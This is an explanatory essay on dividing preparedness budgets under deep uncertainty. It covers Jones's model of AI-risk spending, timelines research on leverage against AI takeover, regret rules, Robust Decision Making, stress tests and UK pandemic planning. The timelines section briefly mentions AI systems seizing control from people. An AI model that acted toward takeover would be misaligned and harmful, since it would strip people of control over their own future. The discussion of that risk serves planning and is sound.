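A ministry has a fixed staff of twelve officials, but a government also has to decide how many officials to pay for. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) applies the equal-return rule to this larger question, weighing consumption today against spending that lowers the chance of AI killing everyone. Most of that spending would go to prevention, such as safety research, so the paper's figures are not a budget for emergency response.

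He starts from the value of about $10 million that American government agencies place on preventing one death. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per head. In his model, a single danger arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%, multiplied by the size of the risk and by the value of a life in years of consumption. With cautious figures of 0.01, 1% and 180, the ratio is 1.8%.

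The full model gives much larger numbers. In the baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of that half. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of its output every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

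| Change to Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of output per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| The danger comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

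Because nobody knows the right values, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of US output at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

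The zeros occur when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Solving Jones's equation with his other baseline values gives a threshold of about 0.24%, below which spending isn't worthwhile. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% in the adversarial collaboration is below that, so on their view the best spending is zero. If even a tenth of the concerned group's 20% fell within Jones's ten years, the model would recommend spending 23% of output. His work therefore doesn't settle the dispute between the two groups, but it does show that the best level of spending depends largely on which group is right.

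The weakest part of the model is the effect of spending. Jones had no data for this, so he assumed that spending a year's output would eliminate between 0 and 99% of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. He also assumed that each dollar buys some safety from the start. But the limit is often expert staff, and several hundred billion dollars a year would not create experienced model testers by next spring. The 1% figure is a strong argument that current spending is too low if the risk is anywhere near 1%, but it is little help in judging how fast a government could usefully raise spending.

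Jones looked only at AI, and adding up separate calculations for several dangers gives the wrong answer. *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, which Jones cites, shows that a society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even if the benefit of preventing each one exceeds the cost. A society can judge small projects one at a time because none of them changes how rich it is. Preventing a catastrophe may take several per cent of national income, which leaves the society poorer and makes the next such expense a greater sacrifice.

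Jones's equation can illustrate this. Suppose a country faces three separate dangers, each identical to his baseline. Taken one at a time, each justifies spending 15.8% of output, or 47% in total. Solving for all three together gives about 10% each, or 31% in total. A finance ministry that received these as bids from three departments would have to cut all of them, even if it accepted the reasoning in each.

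Preventing one danger can also make preventing another more valuable. If two independent catastrophes each have a 20% chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving both is 64%. Removing one raises that chance by 16 points, to 80%, and removing the other then adds 20 points. With risks of 1% or 2%, this effect is tiny. The simple table is good enough on both counts for the ministry with twelve officials, whose spending does not change national income.

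### Early or late arrival

When the scenarios in the table are arrival years, the argument is mostly about leverage. Many people who work on AI risk believe that effort aimed at early arrival does more good, because fewer people will have time to help and the danger is greater. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) disputes this. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, without considering how likely each one is.

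The note separates two kinds of benefit. One comes from reducing the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other comes from improving the future in other ways, for example by making it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

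Two of the researchers estimated how good the future would be in each world by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values in charge, and avoiding failures in how people reflect on and combine their values. The multiplication matters because preventing a takeover is worth less if the future then goes badly for another reason.

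| AI research fully automated by the end of | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both researchers rated 2035 highest. They thought a very early arrival would make a seizure of power more likely, and that a late one would give authoritarian governments more influence. On these figures, someone working against takeover should focus on 2027 only if they could cut the risk there by 29% to 54% more than they could in 2035. (The first researcher's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which does not change the order.)

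Forethought concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage if full automation is 2 to 10 years away, and that other work to improve the future has the most leverage if full automation is more than 10 years away. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now should lean towards the early end of the 2-to-10-year range, because skilled people are scarce in a short race. Funders should lean towards the later end, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years, and a slower transition might give them time to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that people can safely control.

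The researchers trusted their general point more than their numbers. They wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the early world first. That warning is fair, since the two researchers' own estimates for 2027 and 2035 differed by a factor of about four or five.

The case for favouring early arrival also has published numbers. *Timelines to what?*, a post on the blog of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, is about when the most important decisions about AI will happen, which may be years before or after the technology arrives. It takes its starting weights from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and multiplies them by an estimate of leverage.

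| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The post gives two reasons for the higher leverage of early years. The problem will be less neglected later, because world leaders and others will have joined in, and people can plan more precisely for a world in which they know the companies, the techniques and the politicians. The calculation uses the same allocation formula, with loss and tractability combined into one multiplier, and is just as sensitive to its inputs. The multipliers come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the post they may be "totally wrong". With multipliers of 2, 1, 1 and ½, the period before 2029 gets 32%. With the published multipliers reversed,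 it gets 3% and the period after 2036 gets 71%.

Timing gives a separate reason to prepare for early scenarios first, since work on later ones can often wait. Suppose a ministry thinks AI is equally likely to transform the world in ten years or in twenty, with equal leverage in both cases and a constant staff. If the early date passes quietly, the whole staff will have ten more years to prepare for the later one. With logarithmic returns, the best plan is to spend the entire first decade on the early date. This assumes the later work can be postponed without loss. A ministry can put off writing a shutdown plan for 2045, but it can't fit fifteen years of building trust with another government into five.

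Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, weighs a similar list of arguments and finds those for early arrival slightly stronger. He suggests planning around the 30th percentile of a forecast, the date by which the event is 30% likely. In the Daniel Kokotajlo forecast that Ord reproduced, that date is early 2029, about a year before the median. He also says people should specialise, with staff at AI companies and in key government jobs concentrating on very early arrival and school pupils on later dates.

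Since November, the probabilities have changed by more than the estimated difference in leverage. The January note puts the leverage gap between 2027 and 2035 at about 1.5 times at most, and the AI Futures Project's latest revision raised the probability of expert-level AI by the end of 2027 by a larger factor. A planner who accepts even half of that increase should shift skilled staff towards the early scenario, whichever side is right about leverage. Grants and long-term programmes can stay aimed at the 2030s, because that gives the money more time to be useful.

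### Whether under-preparing always costs more

People who want more preparation often argue that preparing too much does little harm compared with preparing too little, a comparison that Sarma and colleagues set out. Simple arithmetic helps show how large this asymmetry is.

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and would save 20 units if a disaster happened. It is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is above 5%. At 2% it loses money on average, even though the loss from being unprepared would still be 20 times the cost of preparing. The claim that under-preparing "always" costs more leaves out this probability. It also compares total losses, whereas the ministry has to decide where to put the next official. A loss a hundred times larger justifies a team for the extreme case, but not every further addition to that team. If eight of the twelve officials in the first example worked on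 the extreme case and two on each of the others, the eighth official on the extreme case would do less than a sixth as much good as a third official on the base case (0.06 against 0.40).

Under a fixed budget, over-preparing for one scenario means under-preparing for another, so the asymmetry between over- and under-preparing looks strongest when the alternative is not spending the money.

Some preparations can increase the harm they are meant to reduce. A ministry that responded to a scare by banning defensive uses of AI could leave hospitals more exposed to the next attack. In the formula, such a ban has negative tractability in the severe scenario, so it is not worth having however large the potential loss.

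The downsides of over-preparing are much harder to see than those of under-preparing, so an official who worries mainly about blame has a reason to over-prepare for disasters that people can picture. But false alarms can make the same official look foolish, which is a reason to prepare less. The asymmetry argument works well for cheap measures that stay useful if the disaster never comes, such as trained testers, but poorly for expensive measures that a government cannot easily undo.

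### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

The allocation formula has no limit on loss. A scenario with a probability of one in a million, a loss of 100 million and a tractability of 0.1 has a weight of 10. Added to the first example, it would take 83% of the ministry's budget. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could claim almost the whole budget, however little evidence they had. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward justifies belief in God.

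Nordhaus imagines that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If the loss from being hit is infinite, society should pay even when the chance of a hit is one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies don't behave like this, and he suggests treating total ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Jones's value of $10 million per life also keeps the loss from killing everyone now alive finite. The loss grows if future people count, and a planner who includes trillions of possible descendants can justify almost any spending. Whether to count them is an ethical choice that ministers should make openly. Jones's baseline does not depend on that choice.

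The objection applies less to AI risk, because many estimates of that risk are not tiny. Even the sceptics' figure in the adversarial collaboration is about one in 800. Greenblatt points out that people don't normally think it irrational to enter a lottery with favourable odds and a one in 20,000 chance of winning, to vote, or to campaign for a policy that might slightly reduce the risk of nuclear war. These examples show that small probabilities can be worth acting on, but not how much to spend, since voting takes an hour rather than a fifth of the voter's income.

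At probabilities far below these figures, tractability becomes unknowable too. If a scenario has a one in a billion chance, an official can't tell whether a given measure makes it more or less likely, so a sensible estimate of the benefit is close to zero. That estimate may also have the wrong sign, and multiplying it by the large loss magnifies the error.

A simpler method is to ignore every risk below a fixed probability, as Britain's risk assessment does at one in 100,000. But the result depends on how finely assessors divide a risk. An engineered pandemic with a one in 20,000 chance would be above the cut-off. If assessors instead listed ten equally likely ways for it to happen, each would have a one in 200,000 chance and all ten would be ignored. Officials who use a cut-off need to add up the probabilities of the routes to the same disaster before they apply it.

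## Splitting a budget when probabilities cannot be trusted

The ministry with twelve officials needs probabilities to get a single answer from the allocation formula, but experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters' records on AI are little help. Convergence Analysis, a think tank that studies AI scenarios, notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus did only slightly better than chance in a 2019 tournament on AI progress.

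Planners call this condition deep uncertainty. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) defines it as a state in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how likely future events are or which model best links actions to consequences. A ministry may be deeply uncertain about loss of control, for example, but not about fraud.

Trying to improve forecasts doesn't always help. The Bureau of Reclamation, which operates the US government's dams on the Colorado River, began funding research into better river forecasts in 2004, but the forecasts improved only a little. Its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) acknowledges that the probabilities in its earlier plans failed to convey the real risks and contributed to weak protection against the drought that began in 2000.

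In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests instead of trying to predict the long-term future. A planner dividing a budget would then look for the plan that fails least badly rather than the likeliest future.

### Three rules that need no probabilities

Suppose the ministry is choosing among three plans. The base-case plan spends everything on expected problems. The mixed plan buys no-regret measures and keeps a small reserve for emergencies. The tail plan spends most of the budget preparing for a disaster. The ministry considers two futures, a gradual one in which AI harms grow steadily and a severe one that includes a crippling attack. The losses below are invented, and each combines the cost of the plan with the harm that still happens.

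| Plan | Loss, gradual future | Loss, severe future | Regret, gradual future | Regret, severe future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-case plan | 10 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Mixed plan | 14 | 50 | 4 | 10 |
| Tail plan | 25 | 40 | 15 | 0 |

Minimax loss, a rule from the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the plan with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case losses are 100, 50 and 40, so it selects the tail plan. Using this rule amounts to treating the worst future as certain. The tail plan loses 11 more than the mixed plan in the gradual future and only 10 less in the severe one, so it is the better choice only if the severe future is more likely than not.

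Regret is the difference between what a plan loses in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have lost. The smallest loss in the gradual future is 10, so the mixed plan, which loses 14 there, has a regret of 4. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, the rule of choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The three plans' largest regrets are 60, 10 and 15, so the rule selects the mixed plan, with 10. This rule is less pessimistic than minimax loss because it also counts the waste of over-preparing.

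Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means setting limits on what is acceptable and choosing a plan that stays within them in every future, or in as many as possible. If the ministry will accept a loss of up to 20 in the gradual future and 60 in the severe one, only the mixed plan qualifies. If it will accept 30 and 45, only the tail plan does. With limits of 15 and 45, no plan qualifies, and officials have to relax a limit or invent a better plan. Ministers may find this rule the easiest to use, since it is easier for them to say how many days a hospital may be without its records than to estimate the odds of an attack. But the chosen plan then depends heavily on the limits, much as it would have depended on the probabilities.

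### When a rough range is enough

Distrusting a probability doesn't mean knowing nothing about it. If p is the probability of the severe future, the expected losses are:

- base-case plan: 10 + 90p
- mixed plan: 14 + 36p
- tail plan: 25 + 15p

The mixed plan beats the base-case plan when p is above 4/54, or about 7%, and beats the tail plan when p is below 11/21, or about 52%. Two officials who put the chance of the severe future at 10% and 45% should therefore both choose the mixed plan, without first agreeing on the probability.

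Whether real disagreements fit inside such a range depends on how the severe future is defined. If it is an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in 2026 put the chance at roughly one in six by 2031 and one in three by 2035, and both figures are inside the range. But if it is an existential catastrophe, the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% are on opposite sides of the 7% line. The ministry can then compare the losses from being wrong. The mixed plan's expected loss is about 4 higher than the base-case plan's if the sceptics are right, and about 7 lower if the concerned group is. That mildly favours the mixed plan, though these losses are invented, and the loss from a real existential catastrophe would be far greater than 100.

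Planners can also use probabilities for some parts of a problem but not for others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy, using 100 models with different structures built from published work. It uses probabilities to average over uncertain quantities within each model, and minimax regret between models because there was no trustworthy way to say which structure was right. Allowing for the chance of having the wrong model favoured faster emissions cuts. A ministry could similarly use probabilities for fraud and a regret table for loss of control.

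### Robust Decision Making

A plan may fail for reasons that nobody thought to include in a table of two futures. Researchers at RAND developed a method called Robust Decision Making (RDM) to find those reasons. RDM starts with a plan and searches for futures in which it would fail, whereas conventional analysis starts with a best forecast and chooses the plan that suits it. Lempert and colleagues think the conventional approach leads to gridlock when people disagree about the forecast, and to overconfidence when they accept a forecast that proves wrong.

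The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, had a plan from 2005. It relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it ignored climate change. When RAND helped the agency to re-examine the plan in 2007, the work went through these steps:

1. Officials, analysts and others affected by the decision agree on the plan to test and on what counts as failure. The agency chose a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20% above the best estimate.
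2. Analysts run the plan through a computer model under many sets of assumptions. RAND used 200 futures with different climates, import costs, water-saving technology and success in recycling. The plan failed in about 120 of them.
3. A statistical search finds what the failures have in common. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and only in combination: rainfall at least 10% lower, at least 3% less of it soaking into the aquifers, and climate change reducing imported water more than expected.
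4. Planners repair the plan and run it again. Keeping the 2005 plan but comparing supply with demand every five years, and acting if the gap passed a set limit, cut the failures to about 30.
5. The cycle repeats until the people in charge are willing to accept the failures that remain. The agency added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. A package of every improvement would have removed nearly all of them, but it would have been harder to carry out.

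Most of the gain came from a promise to check and adjust, which is much cheaper than building. The method also helped the agency win support from customers who doubted climate change, because they could see the old plan's weakness without accepting a climate forecast. The 25 remaining failures don't imply a 12.5% chance of failure, since nobody knew how likely each future was.

RDM can also show which assumption a dispute depends on. In 2007 the US Congress debated, and eventually renewed, a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress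 would pay for anyway. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay for none of these losses. Under almost any other assumption about compensation, they would have found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes RDM for AI, arguing that developers' published safety policies control a single company's model releases fairly well but would adapt poorly to a shock that affected many organisations. The diagnosis is plausible, but RDM needs a model that turns assumptions into consequences. Water planners can base theirs on physics and a century of river records, but nobody has a comparably tested model of what would happen after thieves leaked a powerful AI system or a government ordered data centres to shut down. Thousands of runs of an untested model would mostly show what follows from the modellers' guesses.

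Listing the combinations of uncertainties by hand soon becomes impossible. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield, in which five uncertainties produced 486 combinations. They examined each uncertainty separately instead. Another study, by Kilian and colleagues, had 14 uncertainties and more than 15 million combinations. But examining one factor at a time would have missed the weakness in the Californian water plan, which appeared only when three things went wrong together.

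A ministry without a model can still do this kind of search. Its officials could look for the smallest combination of events that would make their emergency plan fail. They might find that the plan can handle any one of a cyberattack, a holiday weekend or the failure of a cloud provider, but fails if all three coincide, because the only person with authority to disconnect the affected systems can't be reached. Naming a deputy would fix that at almost no cost.

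Some AI strategies apply the same logic on a larger scale without simulation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keeping as many options open as possible. They advise against either focusing on winning the race to AGI or trying to slow it.

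### Bank stress tests

Bank regulators routinely make banks hold money for a severe future without estimating how likely it is. In the spring of 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators tested the country's 19 largest banks against two scenarios. In the baseline, which followed private forecasters, unemployment averaged 8.4% that year. In the more adverse scenario, it averaged 8.9% and rose to 10.3% in 2010. The regulators used the adverse scenario to decide how much capital each bank needed, capital being the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Ten banks fell short, by about $75 billion in total, and had to raise the difference.

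Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, worse than the test's adverse scenario for that year, though the 2010 rate was better than the scenario's figure. This shows how quickly conditions can become as bad as a scenario chosen to be severe. The test still helped restore confidence, partly because regulators published each bank's results.

The Federal Reserve now runs the test every year, and the two scenarios still serve different purposes. A bank uses a baseline to check that its ordinary plans, including dividends, leave it with enough capital. The severely adverse scenario sets the size of its "stress capital buffer", the capital it must hold above the minimum. Emirates 24/7's *What are the Fed's bank stress tests and what's new this year?* (2026) explains that a bank with larger projected losses has to hold a larger buffer.

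The 2026 test covered 32 banks and assumed a severe global recession with heavy losses on property. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected losses of more than $708 billion. The banks' main capital ratio, which compares their highest-quality capital with their risk-weighted assets, fell in aggregate by 1.6 percentage points from 12.8% and stayed above the minimum. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026) show large differences between banks. The ratio fell by 2.5 points at Ally, 1.4 at Bank of America and 0.8 at American Express. In a normal year these results would feed into the banks' capital buffers, which have a floor of 2.5 points, so even a bank whose ratio barely falls in the test must hold one. This year the Fed left the existing buffers in place while it revises its models.

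The Fed insists that its scenarios are not forecasts, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*. Regulators therefore don't have to defend a probability, and a bank can't get a smaller buffer by arguing that a recession is unlikely. Regulators still have to justify the scenario's severity, because a harsher recession means a larger buffer.

A ministry could copy this arrangement by planning its annual work around the base case and sizing its emergency reserve by a severe scenario, but the arrangement would work less well than it does for banks. Bank capital absorbs losses from any cause, so a bank that has prepared for a property crash is also partly prepared for a fraud or a war. An official trained for an engineered pandemic is much less useful when the power grid fails. One severe scenario can therefore set the size of a bank's whole buffer, but a ministry needs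 several, and it should favour reserves that it can move between them.

### The list of futures

The main objection to all these methods is that whoever writes the list of futures can implicitly assign them probabilities. Suppose the ministry judges plans by the share of futures in which the loss stays under 60. If its list has nine versions of the gradual future and one of the severe one, the base-case plan passes in 90% of them. If the list has five of each, the same plan passes in 50%.

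The Bureau of Reclamation faced this problem when it tested rules for sharing the Colorado River in 400 possible futures, with no probabilities attached. Its engineers want Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet, because slightly below that level Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity and may not deliver water reliably. For each plan, the table gives the share of futures in which the lake stays above 3,500 feet through 2039, the ten-year average river flow at or below which the plan would probably fail at least once, and the largest annual cut in water deliveries. Flows and cuts are in millions of acre-feet, and an acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.

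| Plan | Futures in which the lake stays high enough | Flow at which the plan fails | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 4% | 19.6 | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 11.9 | 1.48 |
| Supply Driven | 35% | 12.5 | 2.1 |
| Preferred | 58% | 10.1 | 3.6 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 94% | 8.1 | 4.0 |

The percentages depend on how many dry futures the analysts included, and a wetter list would have raised all of them. The flow figures depend much less on that mix, and readers can compare them with the river's record. The driest ten years so far averaged 11.8, and the bureau expects the decade ending in 2026 to average about 11.5. The Supply Driven plan therefore fails in conditions that have already happened, while the Preferred plan fails only if the river becomes about 15% drier than in its worst recorded decade. Readers still have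 to judge how likely that is, but the judgment is now explicit.

The two measures rank the plans differently. Supply Driven does better than Basic Coordination on the share of futures but worse on flow, partly because the measures cover slightly different periods. Officials who choose a measure of robustness after seeing the results can pick the one that favours their plan.

No method can find a failure outside the range of futures it searches. When the bureau published a draft in January 2026, Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reported complaints that the draft's flow estimates left out future scarcity due to climate change. The July version includes ten-year flows as much as 42% below the driest decade on record. AI has no such record, so it matters more who draws up the list of futures. The ministry should include futures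 proposed by people who think its officials are too relaxed and by people who think they are too worried.

### The worst case somebody happened to include

Minimax rules are particularly sensitive to which futures are listed. Suppose the ministry's table also included an extreme future, with losses of 500 under the base-case plan, 480 under the mixed plan and 300 under the tail plan. The mixed plan's largest regret would rise from 10 to 180, and minimax regret would now pick the tail plan. It would do so even if the new future had a one in a billion chance, because the rule ignores probabilities.

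Minimax regret ignores a disaster that no plan can affect. If all three plans lost 1,000 in the extreme future, every plan would have zero regret there and the mixed plan would still win. Minimax loss couldn't rank the plans, because they would all have the same worst result. This matches Nordhaus's point that outcomes nobody can change shouldn't affect the choice of policy.

For a disaster that plans can affect, the best reply is to go back to rough probability ranges. Suppose officials put the probability of the severe future at 20%. The tail plan has a lower expected loss than the mixed plan only if the probability of the extreme future is above about 3.6%. Many forecasters would be willing to say it is below 3.6%, even though few could say whether it is 0.01% or 0.1%.

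Minimax regret has a stranger flaw, in that adding a plan nobody wants can change which plan it selects. If planners add an all-out plan that loses 60 in the gradual future and 10 in the severe one, the smallest loss in the severe future falls from 40 to 10. The mixed plan's largest regret then rises to 40 and the tail plan's to 30, so the rule switches to the tail plan, although neither plan's losses have changed. Comparing expected losses avoids this problem, and the mixed plan still has the lowest expected loss when the severe future's probability is between 7% and 52%. A ministry that uses a regret table should use it to find plans worth discussing, then check them against a range of probabilities.

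### What robustness costs

A plan that works in many futures is usually not the best one in the future that arrives. If the severe future never comes, the ministry's mixed plan will have lost 14, which is 4 more than the base-case plan would have lost. Rules based only on the worst case can add much more than 4 to the loss, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, says the equivalent of minimax loss is often too conservative.

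The Colorado River plan that kept Lake Powell high enough in 94% of futures could cut deliveries by 4 million acre-feet a year, in a system where Arizona, California and Nevada normally share 7.5 million. (The cuts in the table include assumed reductions for Mexico.) The bureau preferred a plan that succeeds in 58% of futures because its average cuts are smaller than those of the more protective plans, even though its largest cut is bigger than Enhanced Coordination's. The Interior Department (2026) adopted that framework on 21 August. *None for Utah, but big cuts for Arizona* (Hager, 2026) reports that cities around Phoenix and Tucson will be hardest hit. The states had failed to agree after four years of talks, so although the analysis clarified the choice, it did not persuade those who would lose water to accept it.

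Testing a plan for robustness can also save money by identifying spending that can wait. *Robust decision-making in the water sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) applied RDM to the long-term investment plan of Lima's water utility. The utility was able to postpone lower-priority projects until it knew more about climate and demand, and regulators and budget officials became more willing to support the plan. An AI ministry could similarly put off buying equipment that suppliers can deliver in a month.

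## Choosing which severe cases to plan for: UK pandemic planning before 2020

The ministry with twelve officials can't write a detailed plan for every severe case, however it divides its time. British pandemic planners also had to choose which cases to plan for, and a public inquiry has since documented their choice. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, UK risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the gravest civil emergency the country could face. Britain had a pandemic strategy, stocks of protective equipment and regular exercises, and in 2019 many people at home and abroad thought it was among the best-prepared countries in the world.

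The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which could compel witnesses to testify, reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) found that the country had planned for only one kind of pandemic, and to live through it rather than stop it.

### How officials built a worst case

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office compiled the national risk assessment, a classified document that departments and local emergency planners used to decide what to prepare for. The assessment could not cover every possible emergency, so it grouped them and represented each group with a reasonable worst-case scenario, which it defined as "a challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk". The department responsible for each subject designed the scenarios, so health officials wrote the ones for infectious disease.

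A scenario had to be representative of the possible consequences of the group of risks and meet a minimum likelihood. In 2014 and 2016 the secretariat excluded any scenario with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening at least once in the next five years. In 2019 the minimum was 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years.

Pandemic influenza was far above the probability cut-off. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his officials told him that the chance of a pandemic was 3% in any year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. A 3% annual chance is about 14% over five years, nearly 3,000 times the cut-off.

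The secretariat meant these scenarios as yardsticks, like the recessions in bank stress tests, but people did not always read them that way. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, warned that a reasonable worst case could be mistaken for a prediction. The government may have made the opposite mistake in 2020. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, the former cabinet secretary Lord Sedwill testified that the government acted slowly because it focused on how likely the worst case was and not enough on what was likely to happen.

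### Two scenarios with a gap between them

The risk assessments held only two reasonable worst cases for human infectious disease.

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths, half the population ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 ill |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths, 30 million ill | 101 to 1,000 deaths, 2,000 to 10,000 ill |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths, 32.8 million ill | 200 deaths, 2,000 ill |

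The emerging-disease figures came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that caused one confirmed infection and no deaths in Britain. In 2013 an expert committee advised that a new infection of this kind was probable, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The Department of Health still used SARS as its only model. SARS had not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic, so planners concluded from the scenario that only influenza could cause one.

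The scenarios also made different assumptions about the response. The influenza scenario left out any effect of government action because officials thought it too hard to predict, while the 2019 emerging-disease scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Part of the 4,100-fold difference between the 2019 death estimates therefore reflects that assumption rather than the diseases themselves. Covid-19 could kill on the scale of the influenza scenario, and it needed the measures assumed in the emerging-disease scenario on a scale that nobody had planned.

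A budget calculation based on this table would have repeated the mistake. Influenza, with a 3% chance each year of causing 750,000 deaths, would cause an expected 22,500 deaths a year. The emerging disease would cause at most 200, even if an outbreak were certain every year. If effort were equally useful against both, the allocation formula would give influenza 99% of the budget. If the table also included a pandemic of some other virus, with an invented 1% chance each year of causing 500,000 deaths, the formula would give that pandemic 18%, or about two officials in a ministry of twelve.

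Planners left out a coronavirus pandemic before they applied the likelihood cut-off, when health officials used a SARS-sized outbreak to represent every emerging disease. The cut-off itself probably would not have excluded one. After SARS and the 2015 outbreak of the related virus MERS in South Korea, an assessor could hardly have put the chance of a coronavirus pandemic below 1 in 20,000 over five years.

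### What was missing in 2020

Hallett identified five flaws in the risk assessments. Officials relied on a single pandemic scenario, planned to deal with the impact of a disease instead of preventing the disease, neglected how one emergency can set off another, overlooked long-term weaknesses such as poor health, and failed to connect the assessments to what the country could do.

Reliance on influenza had its clearest effect on testing. Public Health England, then the agency responsible for infectious disease, expected to develop a test for a new disease and pass it to laboratories, mostly in the NHS. It considered a few hundred cases a large outbreak of a dangerous new disease. In January 2017 it acknowledged that laboratories might run short of capacity, but its chief executive told the inquiry that it did nothing before Covid-19 to allow rapid expansion. Capacity for contact tracing and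 specialist care was also small. After the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, local health teams could follow up the contacts of a single patient, and England set up four specialist centres for dangerous airborne infections, with eight beds in total.

The Department of Health decided not to plan for prevention. In the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011*, Britain's only pandemic strategy, it judged that containing a new virus, either abroad or on arrival, was almost certainly impossible. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die, which comes to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. Local planners were to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks.

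Hancock told the inquiry that this doctrine was a bigger error than choosing the wrong virus. He had a reason to blame the strategy he inherited, since he had been in charge of it for 18 months before the pandemic, but his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him. England's chief medical officer, Sir Christopher Whitty, partly agreed, adding that a country also needs a plan for when containment fails. The evidence supports Hancock, because a government that had tried to stop influenza would have needed laboratories, tracers and isolation facilities, and could have used them against a coronavirus.

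Isolation came closest to being ready. In February 2016, officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice. The simulated outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people the year before, and discussed using hotels. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. None of the actions was assigned to anyone. The department never produced the briefing or planned for quarantine, and by September 2016 it had suspended its study of East Asian quarantine methods to free staff for other work.

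That October more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, when the virus was already widespread, so nobody could practise stopping it. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, but other crises later displaced much of the follow-up work. Hallett found that no one in the health department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

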